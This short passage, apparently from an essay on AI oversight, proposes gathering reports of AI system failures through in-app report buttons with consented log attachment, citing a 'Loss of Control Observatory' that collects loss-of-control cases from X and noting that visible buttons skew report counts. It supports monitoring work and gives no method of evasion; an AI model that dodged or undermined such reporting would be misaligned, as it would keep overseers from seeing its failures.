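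Users of these systems can sometimes see the failures. The Loss of Control Observatory already collects such cases from posts on X. A dedicated service could reach more people by adding a report button to widely used programs and, with the user's consent, attaching the relevant log. Programs with an easy-to-find button would still receive more reports than equally faulty programs without one.
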